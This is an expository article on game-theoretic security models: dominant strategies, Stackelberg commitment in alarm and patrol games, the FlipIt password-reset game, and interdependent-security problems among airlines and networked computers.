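# Dominant Strategy, Evolutionarily Stable Strategy and Shapley Value in Security Games

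## How a security problem becomes a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose. In a security game, players such as an airport police force and a terrorist group, or a computer network's operator and an intruder, attack or defend something of value. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) uses a narrower definition, standard in much of the research, in which one defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets and one attacker picks a target to hit. The wider definition also covers games among several defenders who face a common threat, such as companies whose shared network links mean that a break-in at one puts the others at risk.

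A solution concept is a rule for working out, from the description of a game, how the players will or should act, or how they should divide what they achieve together. A dominant strategy is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better, so looking for one shows whether a single action is best regardless. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) does better than any rare alternative once nearly everyone in a population uses it, so it is used to study which strategies survive in a population. The Shapley value measures how much each player contributed. It is the player's average marginal contribution (the amount by which the total rises when that player joins) over all orders in which the group could assemble.

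Dominance dates from the first years of game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established the field with a book in 1944, and in 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, devised the game that soon became famous as the prisoner's dilemma. Each of its two players has a dominant strategy, and both end up worse off than if neither had used it. Dresher later wrote one of the first game-theoretic studies of arms inspection, which is similar to the game worked through below. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 to measure how much taking part in a game is worth to a player. The evolutionarily stable strategy came from biology, where John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species so often settle their fights without using their most dangerous weapons.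 Their explanation required only that animals with more successful behaviour leave more offspring, not that the animals reason.

### The alarm game

An intrusion detection system scans a network's activity for signs of a break-in, and its operator must decide how readily it raises the alarm. Suppose each alarm costs 1 to investigate and each missed attack costs 5. An operator who expects an attack one time in ten can treat this as an ordinary decision. Silence costs 5 × 1/10 = 0.5 on average and an alarm costs 1, so silence is the better choice. But the one-in-ten estimate assumes that the intruder doesn't know the policy. An intruder who learns that the alarm never sounds gains by attacking every time, and silence then costs 5.

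In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) compared two ways for a firm to configure an intrusion detection system, one that models the intruder as a player and a simpler one that does not. They found that the first method leads to lower costs under most circumstances, because the simpler one often makes the system too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024), a review of 80 papers, reproduces a small game that models the problem and credits it to a 2003 paper by Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first and the attacker's second.

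| | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **No alarm** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

The defender and the attacker are the players, and the rows and columns are their pure strategies, meaning actions chosen with certainty. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much better one outcome is for a player than another. The defender loses 1 by raising an alarm, whether or not there is an attack. The attacker loses 1 by attacking when there is an alarm and gains 5 by attacking when there is none.

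A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other. If the attacker attacks, the defender's best response is to raise the alarm (−1 beats −5). If the defender is certain to raise the alarm, the attacker's best response is to wait (0 beats −1). If the attacker waits, the defender's best response is to stay silent (0 beats −1), and if the defender stays silent, the attacker's best response is to attack, which completes the cycle. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. It is strict if every such change makes that player worse off. None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one a player gains by changing strategy.

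Players can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing actions at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. To find an equilibrium here, let p be the probability that the defender raises the alarm and q the probability that the attacker attacks.

- Attacking earns the attacker −1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 6p on average, and waiting earns 0. If 5 − 6p were above or below zero, the attacker would have a definite preference and the chase would start again. So 5 − 6p = 0, and p = 5/6.
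- An alarm earns the defender −1 in either column, and silence earns −5q. These are equal when q = 1/5.

At these values the defender gets −1 and the attacker gets 0. In thirty rounds there are, on average, twenty false alarms, five detected attacks and one undetected attack. In the other four rounds there is no attack and no alarm.

In equilibrium, each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs, not their own, which has counterintuitive effects. If the defender lost 10 instead of 5 from a missed attack, the alarm probability would stay at 5/6 and the attack rate would fall from 1/5 to 1/10. Harsher punishment in this game reduces alarms but not attacks. If a caught attacker lost 5 instead of 1, the defender would cut the alarm probability from 5/6 to 1/2, and the attack rate would stay at 1/5.

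### Committing first

The Nash calculation assumes that neither side sees the other's choice. Real defenders often cannot hide their strategy, because patrols and routines form patterns and an attacker may watch for weeks. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, usually the defender, commits to a strategy first, and the other observes it and responds. The attacker observes the probability of each defensive action but not which action the defender has randomly selected that day.

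*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome depends on what the attacker can observe. Two routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. The defender gets 1 for a caught attack and −1 for a successful one, while the attacker gets −1 and 3. If the attacker sees where the sensor is, the attack comes down the other route and the defender gets −1. If the defender instead places the sensor by tossing a coin and the attacker knows only the odds, the attacker's best plan is to attack along both routes. Exactly one attack then fails, and the defender gets 0.

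In the alarm game the defender can commit to any alarm probability, and the attacker replies to it:

| Alarm probability | Attacker's average payoff from attacking | Attacker's reply | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | attack | −5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | attack | −3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | attack | −1.8 |
| 5/6 | 0 | either | −5/6 if the attacker waits, −5/3 if not |
| 0.84 | −0.04 | wait | −0.84 |
| 1 | −1 | wait | −1 |

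If the defender raises an alarm with probability below 5/6, the attacker attacks, and raising alarms more often limits the damage. Above 5/6 the attacker waits, so raising alarms more often only adds false alarms. The defender's best commitment is therefore exactly 5/6, where the attacker is indifferent between attacking and waiting. If the attacker then waits, the defender gets −5/6, which is better than the Nash payoff of −1.

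The alarm probability is the same as in the Nash equilibrium, and only the attacker's behaviour has changed. In the Nash equilibrium some attacks have to occur, since a defender who expected none would stop raising alarms. A committed defender cannot stop, and keeps spending resources on alarms after the attacker has left. The advantage disappears if the attacker suspects that the defender will secretly raise fewer alarms. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this kind of leadership as a natural part of inspection games, the family to which the alarm game belongs. An inspector announces and commits to a strategy, and so leads an inspectee who may want to hide illegal acts.

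Committing to a strategy never leaves the defender worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, provided that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) explains that the defender can always commit to their Nash strategy. The attacker's Nash strategy is already a best response to it, so the attacker's reply will be at least as good for the defender. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves the result for two-player games in general.

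Sometimes commitment changes the defender's strategy as well. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a row player chooses between a and b and a column player between c and d. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are (1, 1) and (3, 0) in row a and (0, 0) and (2, 1) in row b. Row a gives the row player 1 more than row b against either column, so without commitment the row player chooses a, the column player chooses c, and the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits to choosing a and b with equal probability, the column player is willing to choose d, and the row player gets 2.5 on average, despite playing the dominated strategy b half the time.

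The defender gets −5/6 only if the attacker, who is indifferent, waits. If the attacker attacks, the defender gets −5/3. Most of the literature uses a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Collins and colleagues instead define the equilibrium with ties broken against the leader. Under that rule the alarm game has no best commitment, because 0.84 is worse than 0.835, which is worse than 0.834, and so on down to the limit, where the attacker is indifferent and attacks. In practice the defender can commit to 0.84, where the attacker strictly prefers to wait, and lose less than 0.01 compared with −5/6.

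The size of the step matters more than it seems. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixed one at which the follower has an equally good reply that hurts the leader. The alarm game is therefore the normal case when the defender's best commitment is mixed. An attacker who slightly misjudges the odds, or does not mind a small loss, can still attack at 0.84. If the defender commits to 0.9 instead, the defender loses 0.9 and an attacker would lose 0.4 on average, which is probably the better choice for the defender.

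In *Commitment versus Flexibility*, Leshem and Tabbach found that an enforcer who moves first by committing sometimes does worse than one who waits and adjusts to the offender's move. The same is true in the alarm game. A defender who could see each attack before deciding would raise the alarm only then, so the attacker would wait and the defender would get 0.

### Predicting and prescribing

A solution concept can predict what the players will do or prescribe what one of them should do. Collins and colleagues point out that classical game theory mostly uses equilibria for prediction. Players adjust to one another until nobody gains by changing strategy, and no player has to calculate the equilibrium. Work on cybersecurity uses equilibria for prescription. A defender computes the equilibrium in advance and then carries out the strategy.

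In the Nash equilibrium of the alarm game, the attacker attacks one time in five and the defender raises the alarm five times in six. This is a reasonable prediction, at least on paper, but weak advice to the defender. A defender who always raises the alarm gets −1 whatever the attacker does. The equilibrium strategy also yields −1 if the attacker also plays its equilibrium strategy, but −5/3 if the attacker attacks. The defender has a positive reason to choose an alarm probability near 5/6 only when it can commit to that choice, because only then does the choice deter the attacker.

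Prescription also requires more information. The number 5/6 comes from the attacker's payoffs, which the attacker has no reason to publish. If a successful attack were worth 9 to the attacker instead of 5, the border would lie at 9/10. A defender who had committed to 5/6 would then face an attack every time and get −5/3, whereas the crude policy of constant alarms would have secured −1. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan give this as the drawback of the method they prefer, since an attack probability is easier to estimate than an intruder's preferences. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the attacker's need for information differs too. A follower in a Stackelberg equilibrium has seen the defender's strategy and can respond to it without knowing the defender's payoffs, while an attacker in a Nash equilibrium has to work out the strategy from those payoffs. They suspect that this is one reason why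 deployed systems use the Stackelberg model, among them ARMOR, which schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigns air marshals to flights.

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Intrusion Detection in Access Control Systems* (Hammar, 2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Alpcan and Başar, works through a more realistic game with an unreliable sensor. The sensor gives an alert in two out of three attacks and in one out of three cases without an attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks one time in five, and the defender acts on 86% of alerts and never acts without one. This is much more like a real security desk, but Hammar notes that the parameters are hard to determine and that the equilibrium depends greatly on the payoffs.

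The three concepts differ in whether they advise players or predict behavior. A player who has a dominant strategy can find it from their own payoffs, without guessing what the opponent wants, so it is the least demanding kind of advice. An ESS is primarily a prediction about which strategy becomes common, whether or not it benefits anyone. The Shapley value prescribes how a group should divide a joint result, and does not predict how anyone will act. It does not apply to the alarm game, which has only one defender and so no joint result to divide.

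## Testing whether an attacker or a defender has a dominant strategy

Let s and s′ be two strategies of the same player, and let u(s, t) be the player's payoff from using s when the other players take the combination of actions t. Strategy s strictly dominates s′ if u(s, t) > u(s′, t) for every possible t. It weakly dominates s′ if u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every t, with a strict inequality for at least one t. A strategy is strictly dominant if it strictly dominates every other strategy the player has, and weakly dominant if it weakly dominates every other.

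A strategy can dominate another without being dominant, since a third may do better against some of the opponent's choices. Most tests of a security game find no dominant strategy, as in the alarm game, but do find strategies that a player can discard. A player can safely discard a strictly dominated strategy in a simultaneous game because no belief about the other players could justify using it, as a course chapter on MIT OpenCourseWare explains. The dominating strategy has a higher expected payoff under every belief.

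The inequalities contain only one player's payoffs, so players can test their own strategies without estimating anyone else's payoffs. The other players' strategies appear only as t, which ranges over everything they could do. To test whether a terrorist group has a dominant strategy, an airport police force has to estimate the group's payoffs but can ignore its own.

The test goes as follows.

1. Write out the player's payoffs with a row for each action and a column for each combination of the others' actions.
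2. Mark the highest payoff in each column. If one row alone has the highest payoff in every column, it is strictly dominant. If it ties for highest in some columns and no other row is identical to it, it is weakly dominant.
3. If there is no such row, compare the rows in pairs and delete any row that another row beats in every column.
4. Check each remaining row against mixtures of the others. A weighted average of two rows can beat a third in every column even if neither does so alone. In a large table, a linear program finds the weights that make the smallest margin as large as possible.
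5. Do the same for the other player, leaving out the deleted actions, and go back and forth until there is nothing left to delete.

The table doesn't need columns for the other players' mixed strategies. A payoff against a mixture is an average over columns, so a row with the highest payoff in every column also has the highest payoff against every mixture. A mixed strategy can never be strictly dominant, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it mixes and cannot exceed all of them. A player who needs to randomise therefore has no strictly dominant strategy.

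Step 5 requires more knowledge than the others. To delete an action because the opponent will never use some reply, a player must know the opponent's payoffs and trust the opponent not to blunder. The next round also requires the player to trust that the opponent expects the player not to blunder. The order of deletion does not affect the result when every deleted action is strictly dominated, but deleting weakly dominated actions in different orders can leave different games.

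### A patrol with one unit and three targets

Suppose a defender has one patrol unit and three targets, and an attacker picks one target to hit. The attacker gets 10 from target A if it is unguarded and 4 if it is guarded. The figures are 6 and 1 for target B, and 3 and −1 for target C. The attacker's payoffs are then:

| | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 4 | 10 | 10 |
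| **Attack B** | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| **Attack C** | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The attacker has no dominant strategy, since B is best in the first column and A is best in the other two. But A beats C in every column, and C would stay dominated however many units the defender had, because the worst result at A (4) is better than the best result at C (3).

For the defender, by contrast, no placement of the unit dominates another at the start under the standard assumptions that Tambe, Jain and colleagues describe in *Game Theory for Security*. Guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker if the attack comes there, and payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether a unit was covering it. Each placement is therefore the best one if the attacker hits the target it covers.

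Once attacking C is eliminated, guarding C never stops an attack. Guarding A is better if the attack comes at A but no better if it comes at B, so it only weakly dominates guarding C. Tossing a coin to decide between guarding A and guarding B strictly dominates guarding C, because it gives some protection in both cases.

The elimination stops with two targets left, A and B. The attacker prefers B if the unit is at A and A if the unit is at B, while the defender wants the unit to be wherever the attack is. If the unit guards A with probability p, attacking A earns 10 − 6p and attacking B earns 1 + 5p. These are equal at p = 9/11, so the unit spends about 82% of its time at A and the rest at B. The attacker then earns 56/11, or about 5.1, from either target. Attacking C would earn only 3, even though the unit never guards it.

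The deletion of C is more reliable than the 9/11 share. Deleting C required only that a guarded A be worth more to the attacker than an unguarded C, and a defender could be fairly confident of that ranking without trusting any of the numbers. The share depends on the numbers themselves. If an unguarded A were worth 12, it would be 11/13, about 85%.

Now suppose the value of an unguarded C to the attacker rises to 5. Neither A nor B dominates C any longer, since C is better than A when the unit is at A and better than B when the unit is at B. But an attacker who chooses A with probability 5/11 and B with probability 6/11 gets 56/11 if the unit is at either of them, and more if it is at C. Since 56/11 is greater than 5, this mixture strictly dominates C, and the defender can still ignore C. If an unguarded C were worth more than 56/11, the defender would have to guard it some of the time.

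### FlipIt and dominance within a class

FlipIt differs from the patrol game in that players choose times instead of places. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) devised it to model intruders who take over a system without the owner noticing. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password. Either can take it at any moment by making a move, which for the defender might be resetting the password and for the attacker stealing it again. Each move has a cost, and players find out who held the resource only when they move themselves. A player's benefit is the fraction of time they control the resource minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

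A strategy in FlipIt is a rule for when to move, and there are too many such rules to list in a payoff table, so van Dijk and colleagues look for dominance within a class of strategies. A strategy is strongly dominant (their term for strictly dominant) if it gives the player a higher payoff than any other strategy in the player's class, whichever strategy the opponent chooses from their own class. One class they study is renewal strategies, in which the player draws each gap between moves independently from the same probability distribution. A periodic strategy has equal gaps and a random starting time.

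Their main result for this class is that, among strategies with the same average rate of moves, the periodic one is strongly dominant against any renewal or periodic opponent. The rate fixes the cost, so these strategies differ only in how much of the time they control the resource. A player controls the resource when their last move is more recent than the opponent's, so they want the time since that move to be as short as possible. Irregular gaps between moves make it longer on average, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and late in a long gap the last move is old.

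Suppose a defender resets a password once a week on average, and an attacker steals it every four weeks at times unrelated to the resets. The defender has control 87.5% of the time if the resets are evenly spaced, but only about 75.5% of the time if they come at random with exponentially distributed gaps, meaning the chance of a reset in the next hour is always the same.

The word "strongly" is slightly too strong. If the opponent always retakes the resource before the player's shortest gap between moves is over, every move gives the player the same average time in control, and a mildly irregular schedule does exactly as well as a regular one. The dominance is then only weak by the definitions above, but the advice stays the same.

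The result also leaves open how often to move, which depends on the opponent. When both play periodically and a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 1.5, the Nash equilibrium has the defender moving every 3 units of time and the attacker every 4.5. The defender's benefit is 1/3 and the attacker's is 0. If the defender speeds up even slightly, the attacker does best to give up, because each move would then gain less than 1.5 units of control on average, which is less than it costs. van Dijk and colleagues call giving up strongly dominant here too, but because the defender's strategy is fixed, this only means that giving up is the attacker's unique best response to that strategy.

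All this assumes that the attacker cannot see when the defender moved. Suppose instead that the attacker, on stealing the password, learns when the last reset was. This is realistic, since an intruder can find out when a stolen password stops working. After learning the time of one evenly spaced reset, the attacker knows the times of all the others and can steal the password again right after each one. The random schedule gives nothing away, because the time since the last reset is no guide to the next. If each theft costs the attacker as much as 0.91 weeks of control is worth, the attacker's best reply to random weekly resets is to steal the password about every four weeks, whether or not the last reset is visible. The defender's share of control in the example is then:

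| Weekly resets | Attacker moves every four weeks, blind | Attacker sees the last reset and replies optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 87.5% | about 0% |
| Random | 75.5% | 75.5% |

The attacker does not need to know the schedule in advance. Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, built a player that starts with no knowledge of its opponent and learns by trial and error from the times of the opponent's last moves. They proved that it converges to moving immediately after each move of a periodic opponent.

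A periodic defender can still win by resetting often enough. In the example, a theft costs the attacker the equivalent of 6.4 days of control, so resets every six days would make even a perfectly timed theft unprofitable, and the attacker would leave. With resets every seven days, the defender would lose almost everything. Because one day makes that much difference and the defender has only a rough estimate of the attacker's costs, I would not expect anyone to choose an interval near the threshold on purpose.

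Random resets are not dominant for the defender either. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, adding a fixed delay after each move, before the random wait began, raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%. When the attacker's moves cost 1.5 times as much as the defender's, the benefit rose from 0.33 to 0.63. They left open whether any renewal strategy is dominant for the defender when the attacker can see the defender's last move.

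### Committing to a dominated strategy

Dominance can also mislead a player whose opponent sees them move first. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used this game in their 2006 work on computing the best strategy to commit to. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

This is the earlier example from Korzhyk and colleagues with 1 added to each of the row player's payoffs, so Top still strictly dominates Bottom. The row player gets 2 if both players choose at the same time.

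Suppose the row player commits to playing Top with probability p, and the column player sees p but not the final choice. Left earns the column player p and Right earns 1 − p, so the column player chooses Right when p is at most 1/2, assuming the column player breaks ties in the row player's favor. The row player then gets 3 + p, which is 3.5 at p = 1/2. When p is above 1/2, the column player switches to Left and the row player gets 1 + p, which is at most 2. Committing to Bottom outright earns the row player 3, which is also more than 2.

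The dominance test is valid. Within each column, the row player's payoff, 3 + p or 1 + p, rises with p, the probability of playing Top. But the test holds the column fixed, and a commitment that the column player can see can change which column they choose. Raising p just past 1/2 gains the row player almost nothing from playing Top more often and loses 2 because the column player switches.

Conitzer points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that one can also treat a best commitment as an equilibrium of a larger game, in which the first player publicly picks a mixture and the second replies to it. "Always Top" is not dominant in that game, because the second player may reply to it in a way that is worse for the first player than their reply to another mixture. So a player needs to know which game they are in before running the test.

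### When the best commitment is also a Nash strategy

A defender often does not know whether the attacker is watching. If the best commitment were a dominated strategy, the defender would be playing badly against any attacker who had not looked. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that a large class of security games avoids this problem. In these games, any part of a feasible patrol schedule is itself a feasible schedule, so a unit that can cover targets 1, 2 and 3 on one tour can also cover only 1 and 3. Under that condition, and with an attacker who hits one target, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy.

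The first step of the proof is to show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. Now suppose that a best commitment left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then switch to a strategy that achieves the minimum and trim its coverage slightly, so that the attacker's favourite targets remain the favourites. Each of these targets would have more coverage than under the original commitment, and more coverage of the attacked target always helps the defender, so the original commitment was not the best one. The condition on schedules makes this trimming possible.

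In the patrol example the unit covers one target at a time, so the condition holds, and the 9/11 split is right whether or not the attacker is watching. It is the defender's only Nash strategy. As in the alarm game, only the attacker's equilibrium behaviour depends on the defender's payoffs. If a guard saves the defender 8 at A and 4 at B, the attacker in the Nash equilibrium hits A, where a guard does more good, one time in three and B two times in three.

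It follows that the best commitment in these games is never strictly dominated, because a Nash strategy is a best response to some attacker strategy and a strictly dominated strategy is not a best response to any. The defender can therefore safely delete strictly dominated patrols before computing the best commitment. In the game of Top and Bottom, by contrast, deleting Bottom first would cut the row player's payoff from 3.5 to 2.

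The shortcut is valuable because the number of possible patrols grows very quickly. PROTECT, which schedules US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston, uses dominance and equivalence between patrols to shorten the list, according to Tambe and colleagues. A patrol that visits the same places as another but does less at one of them is an obvious one to remove. The theorem does not strictly apply to PROTECT, because PROTECT assumes an attacker who sometimes picks the worse target. The US Coast Guard reports that after tests in Boston, the old patterns in the schedules disappeared and more patrols went to high-value sites. These results are evidence for the system as a whole rather than for the removal of dominated patrols.

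The deduction fails for weak dominance. Suppose the defender in the patrol example has two units, and an attack on a guarded A would hurt less than any attack on B. One best commitment is to keep one unit at A all the time and have the other guard B 40% of the time and stay idle otherwise. The attacker then gets 4 at A, 4 at B and 3 at C, and goes to A. Guarding B all the time weakly dominates this plan but gives the defender no higher payoff, because the attacker chooses A in both cases.

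Federal air marshals do not meet the condition on schedules, because they must fly complete tours. In principle a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that this would work only if the marshal could commit not to intervene in a hijacking and the attacker believed it.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, the defender can do better by sometimes using a strictly dominated strategy. A single patrol either covers targets P and Q together or stays at home. The attacker gets 5 from P if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded, and 4 from Q if it is unguarded and 3 if it is guarded. The defender gets 9 from an attack on P if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, and −3 or −2 from an attack on Q, so the defender much prefers an attack on P. Staying at home is strictly dominated, since going out gives the defender 1 more whichever target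 is attacked. But if the patrol always goes out, the attacker chooses Q and the defender gets −2. If it goes out half the time, the two targets are equally attractive, and the defender gets 9.5 if the attacker then chooses P. If the patrol could guard Q alone, the defender would have no reason to leave it at home. It could guard both targets two-thirds of the time and only Q the rest of the time, and get about 9.67.

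The result also breaks down if the attacker can hit several targets at once, even when units can cover any single target. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard, two simultaneous attacks, a sensitive target X, and two ordinary targets, Y and Z. An attack on X costs the defender 11, or 10 if the guard is there. An attack on Y or Z costs 3, or nothing if the guard is there. The attacker gets 3 from an unguarded X and 1 from a guarded one, and 2 or 0 from each of the others. The defender's payoffs from guarding X, and from tossing a coin between Y and Z, are:

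| Attacks on | Guard X | Coin toss between Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | −13 | −12.5 |
| X and Z | −13 | −12.5 |
| Y and Z | −6 | −3 |

Tossing a coin to choose between guarding Y and Z strictly dominates guarding X. Without commitment, the defender therefore never guards X, the attacker always hits it, and the defender gets −12.5. The defender's best commitment, however, is to guard X two-thirds of the time and Y and Z one-sixth of the time each. This makes X just unattractive enough that both attacks go to Y and Z, and the defender gets −5. Guarding X helps by diverting the attack, since it hardly reduces the damage of an attack on X.

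Korzhyk and colleagues found that in randomly generated games that violated the condition on schedules but had only one attack, the best commitment was almost always still a Nash strategy. With several simultaneous attacks, the best commitment often wasn't a Nash strategy, so a defender who expects coordinated attacks needs to find out whether the attacker is watching before discarding any dominated patrol.

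## Dominant strategies among defenders who share a risk

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The suitcase holding it had started in Malta with another airline, so more careful screening at Pan Am's own check-in desks would not have caught it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses this case as the prototype for a family of problems in which one defender's risk depends on whether the others protect themselves. The players in its game are the defenders, and the attacker is represented only by a fixed probability, like the chance of a fire.

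### Two airlines

Two identical airlines each decide whether to pay c for a system that screens the bags their own passengers check in. An airline without the system has a chance p of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, at a loss of L, and a chance q of passing on a bomb that destroys one of its partner's planes. Screening removes both of these risks, but an airline with the system can still lose a plane to a bomb from its partner, because airlines in this model do not screen transferred bags. An airline can lose L only once, even if there are two bombs.

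(Kunreuther and Heal first describe q as the chance that a dangerous bag moves on once an airline has accepted it. Their payoffs, though, treat it as the overall chance that an unprotected partner passes on a loss, and that is the meaning here.)

An airline's average cost is then:

| | Partner protects | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect** | c | c + qL |
| **Do not protect** | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

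The factor 1 − p appears because the partner's bomb matters only if the airline has not already lost a plane to its own.

If the partner protects, protecting is cheaper when c < pL. If the partner does not, protecting is cheaper when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. So protecting is strictly dominant when c < p(1 − q)L, and not protecting is strictly dominant when c > pL. Between these two values, each defender does best to match the partner's choice, so there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both protect and one where neither does.

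The thresholds differ by pqL. Protection is worth less when the partner is unprotected, because the partner's bags would still cause a share q of the losses that protection would otherwise prevent.

Now let p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1000. The thresholds are 80 and 100, and if nobody protects, each airline loses 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 on average. With three different prices for the screening system, the costs are:

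| | Partner protects | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect at c = 70** | 70 | 270 |
| **Protect at c = 95** | 95 | 295 |
| **Protect at c = 120** | 120 | 320 |
| **Do not protect** | 100 | 280 |

If protection costs 70, each airline does better to protect, whether or not its partner does. If it costs 120, refusing saves an airline 20 when its partner protects and 40 when its partner does not, so both refuse and lose 280 each. Had both protected, they would have paid 120 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises at any cost between 100 and 280. Above 280, refusing is still dominant, and the two airlines' combined cost is lowest when both refuse.

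When protection costs 95, neither choice is dominated, so iterated elimination removes nothing. Each airline does best by matching its partner. If the partner protects, protecting costs 95 and refusing costs 100; if the partner refuses, protecting costs 295 and refusing costs 280. If r is the chance that the partner protects, the expected cost is 95 + 200(1 − r) for protecting and 100r + 280(1 − r) for refusing, so protecting is better only when r is above 0.75. An airline that thinks its partner will probably protect, but puts the chance below 0.75, should therefore refuse, even though each airline would save 185 if both protected instead of both refusing.

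An airline's own protection saves it 100 or 80, while its partner's protection saves it 200 or 180, so its partner's decision matters more to it than its own.

Differences in cost between airlines can make the problem easier or harder. If one airline has a cost of 95 and the other a cost of 70, protecting is dominant for the airline at 70, and once the airline at 95 realises this, it should protect too. If the second airline's cost is 120, refusing is dominant for it, and the airline at 95 should also refuse. Elimination gives a definite answer in both cases, but only if the airline at 95 knows its partner's cost. For one airline to protect and the other to refuse, the first airline's cost must be below 80 and the second's above 100.

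### More than two defenders

With n airlines, Kunreuther and Heal assume that an unprotected airline passes its bomb to each of the others with probability q/(n − 1). An airline that protects while none of the others do then still faces an average loss of

X = [1 − (1 − q/(n − 1))^(n−1)] L,

and protecting is dominant when c < p(L − X). The other threshold stays at pL, since an airline whose partners all protect is in the same position as an airline on its own. With identical airlines, every equilibrium in pure strategies has all of them making the same choice.

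Computers on a network differ in one respect. A bomb destroys one plane, but an intruder who gets into one machine can go on to all the others. If each unprotected machine can infect any other with probability q, protecting is dominant only when c < pL(1 − q)^(n−1). The thresholds in the running example are:

| Number of defenders | Airlines: protecting is dominant below | Computers: protecting is dominant below |
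|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 64 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 1.4 |

The airline threshold hardly changes as airlines are added, because they spread the same transferred bags more thinly. The computer threshold falls towards zero as machines are added. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that protection "can never be a dominant strategy" on such a network if it costs anything. This is strictly true only in the limit of very many machines, but it is nearly true with 20. Ten unprotected machines lose about 879 each on average, and each could avoid this loss by spending 95 on protection if the other nine did too.

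Fire in an apartment building lies between the two, because it spreads to several homes but only to nearby ones. The insurance agent for Heal's building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below. If each floor were a single apartment, four neighbours could pass on a fire, and in the running example the threshold would stop at about 41 however tall the building was.

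Shared risks affect defenders' incentives in different ways. A vaccinated neighbour makes vaccination less useful, so even among identical people, some can choose vaccination while others don't. A burglar alarm with a sign outside sends burglars to houses without one, which gives the neighbours a reason to buy alarms too. A hidden device such as LoJack, which lets police trace a stolen car, protects every car in the area because thieves cannot tell which ones have it. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt which found that buyers of LoJack receive less than a tenth of its total benefit.

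The model's weakest point when the threat is a person is that its probabilities are fixed. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) acknowledges that terrorists look for the airline with the worst security, so protection at one airline raises the risk at the rest. Suppose that a partner's protection raises the chance of a direct loss at an unprotected airline from 0.1 to 0.15. Refusing to protect then costs 150 instead of 100 when the partner protects. At c = 120 refusing is no longer dominant, and each airline's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as it did at c = 95. The paper argues that shifting attacks should generally make it easier to get everyone to protect, but this argument assumes that the risk passed between firms still falls as more of them invest.

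### Tipping

When both outcomes are equilibria, a few defenders who change strategy can lead all the rest to follow, which Heal and Kunreuther call tipping. With ten airlines and the running numbers, an airline that deals with m unprotected partners does best to protect if c is below 100 × (1 − 0.2/9)^m. At c = 85, nobody protecting is an equilibrium, since nine unprotected partners lower the limit to 81.7. If two airlines protect for some outside reason, each of the other eight has at most seven unprotected partners, so its limit is at least 85.4 and it does best to protect whatever the other seven do. At c = 95, seven of the ten must protect before the remaining three all do best to protect whatever the others do.

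Airlines that send many bags to others have more influence. In an example from the 2003 paper, three airlines can each lose 1000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 0.1 chance of a direct loss, a 0.1 chance of passing on a loss, and a cost of 85. Airline 3 has a 0.5 chance of passing one on, and its own cost is high enough for it to refuse. Each airline's risk to others splits evenly between its two partners. The highest cost at which airline 1 should protect is then:

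| | Airline 2 refuses | Airline 2 protects |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 3 refuses** | 71.25 | 75 |
| **Airline 3 protects** | 95 | 100 |

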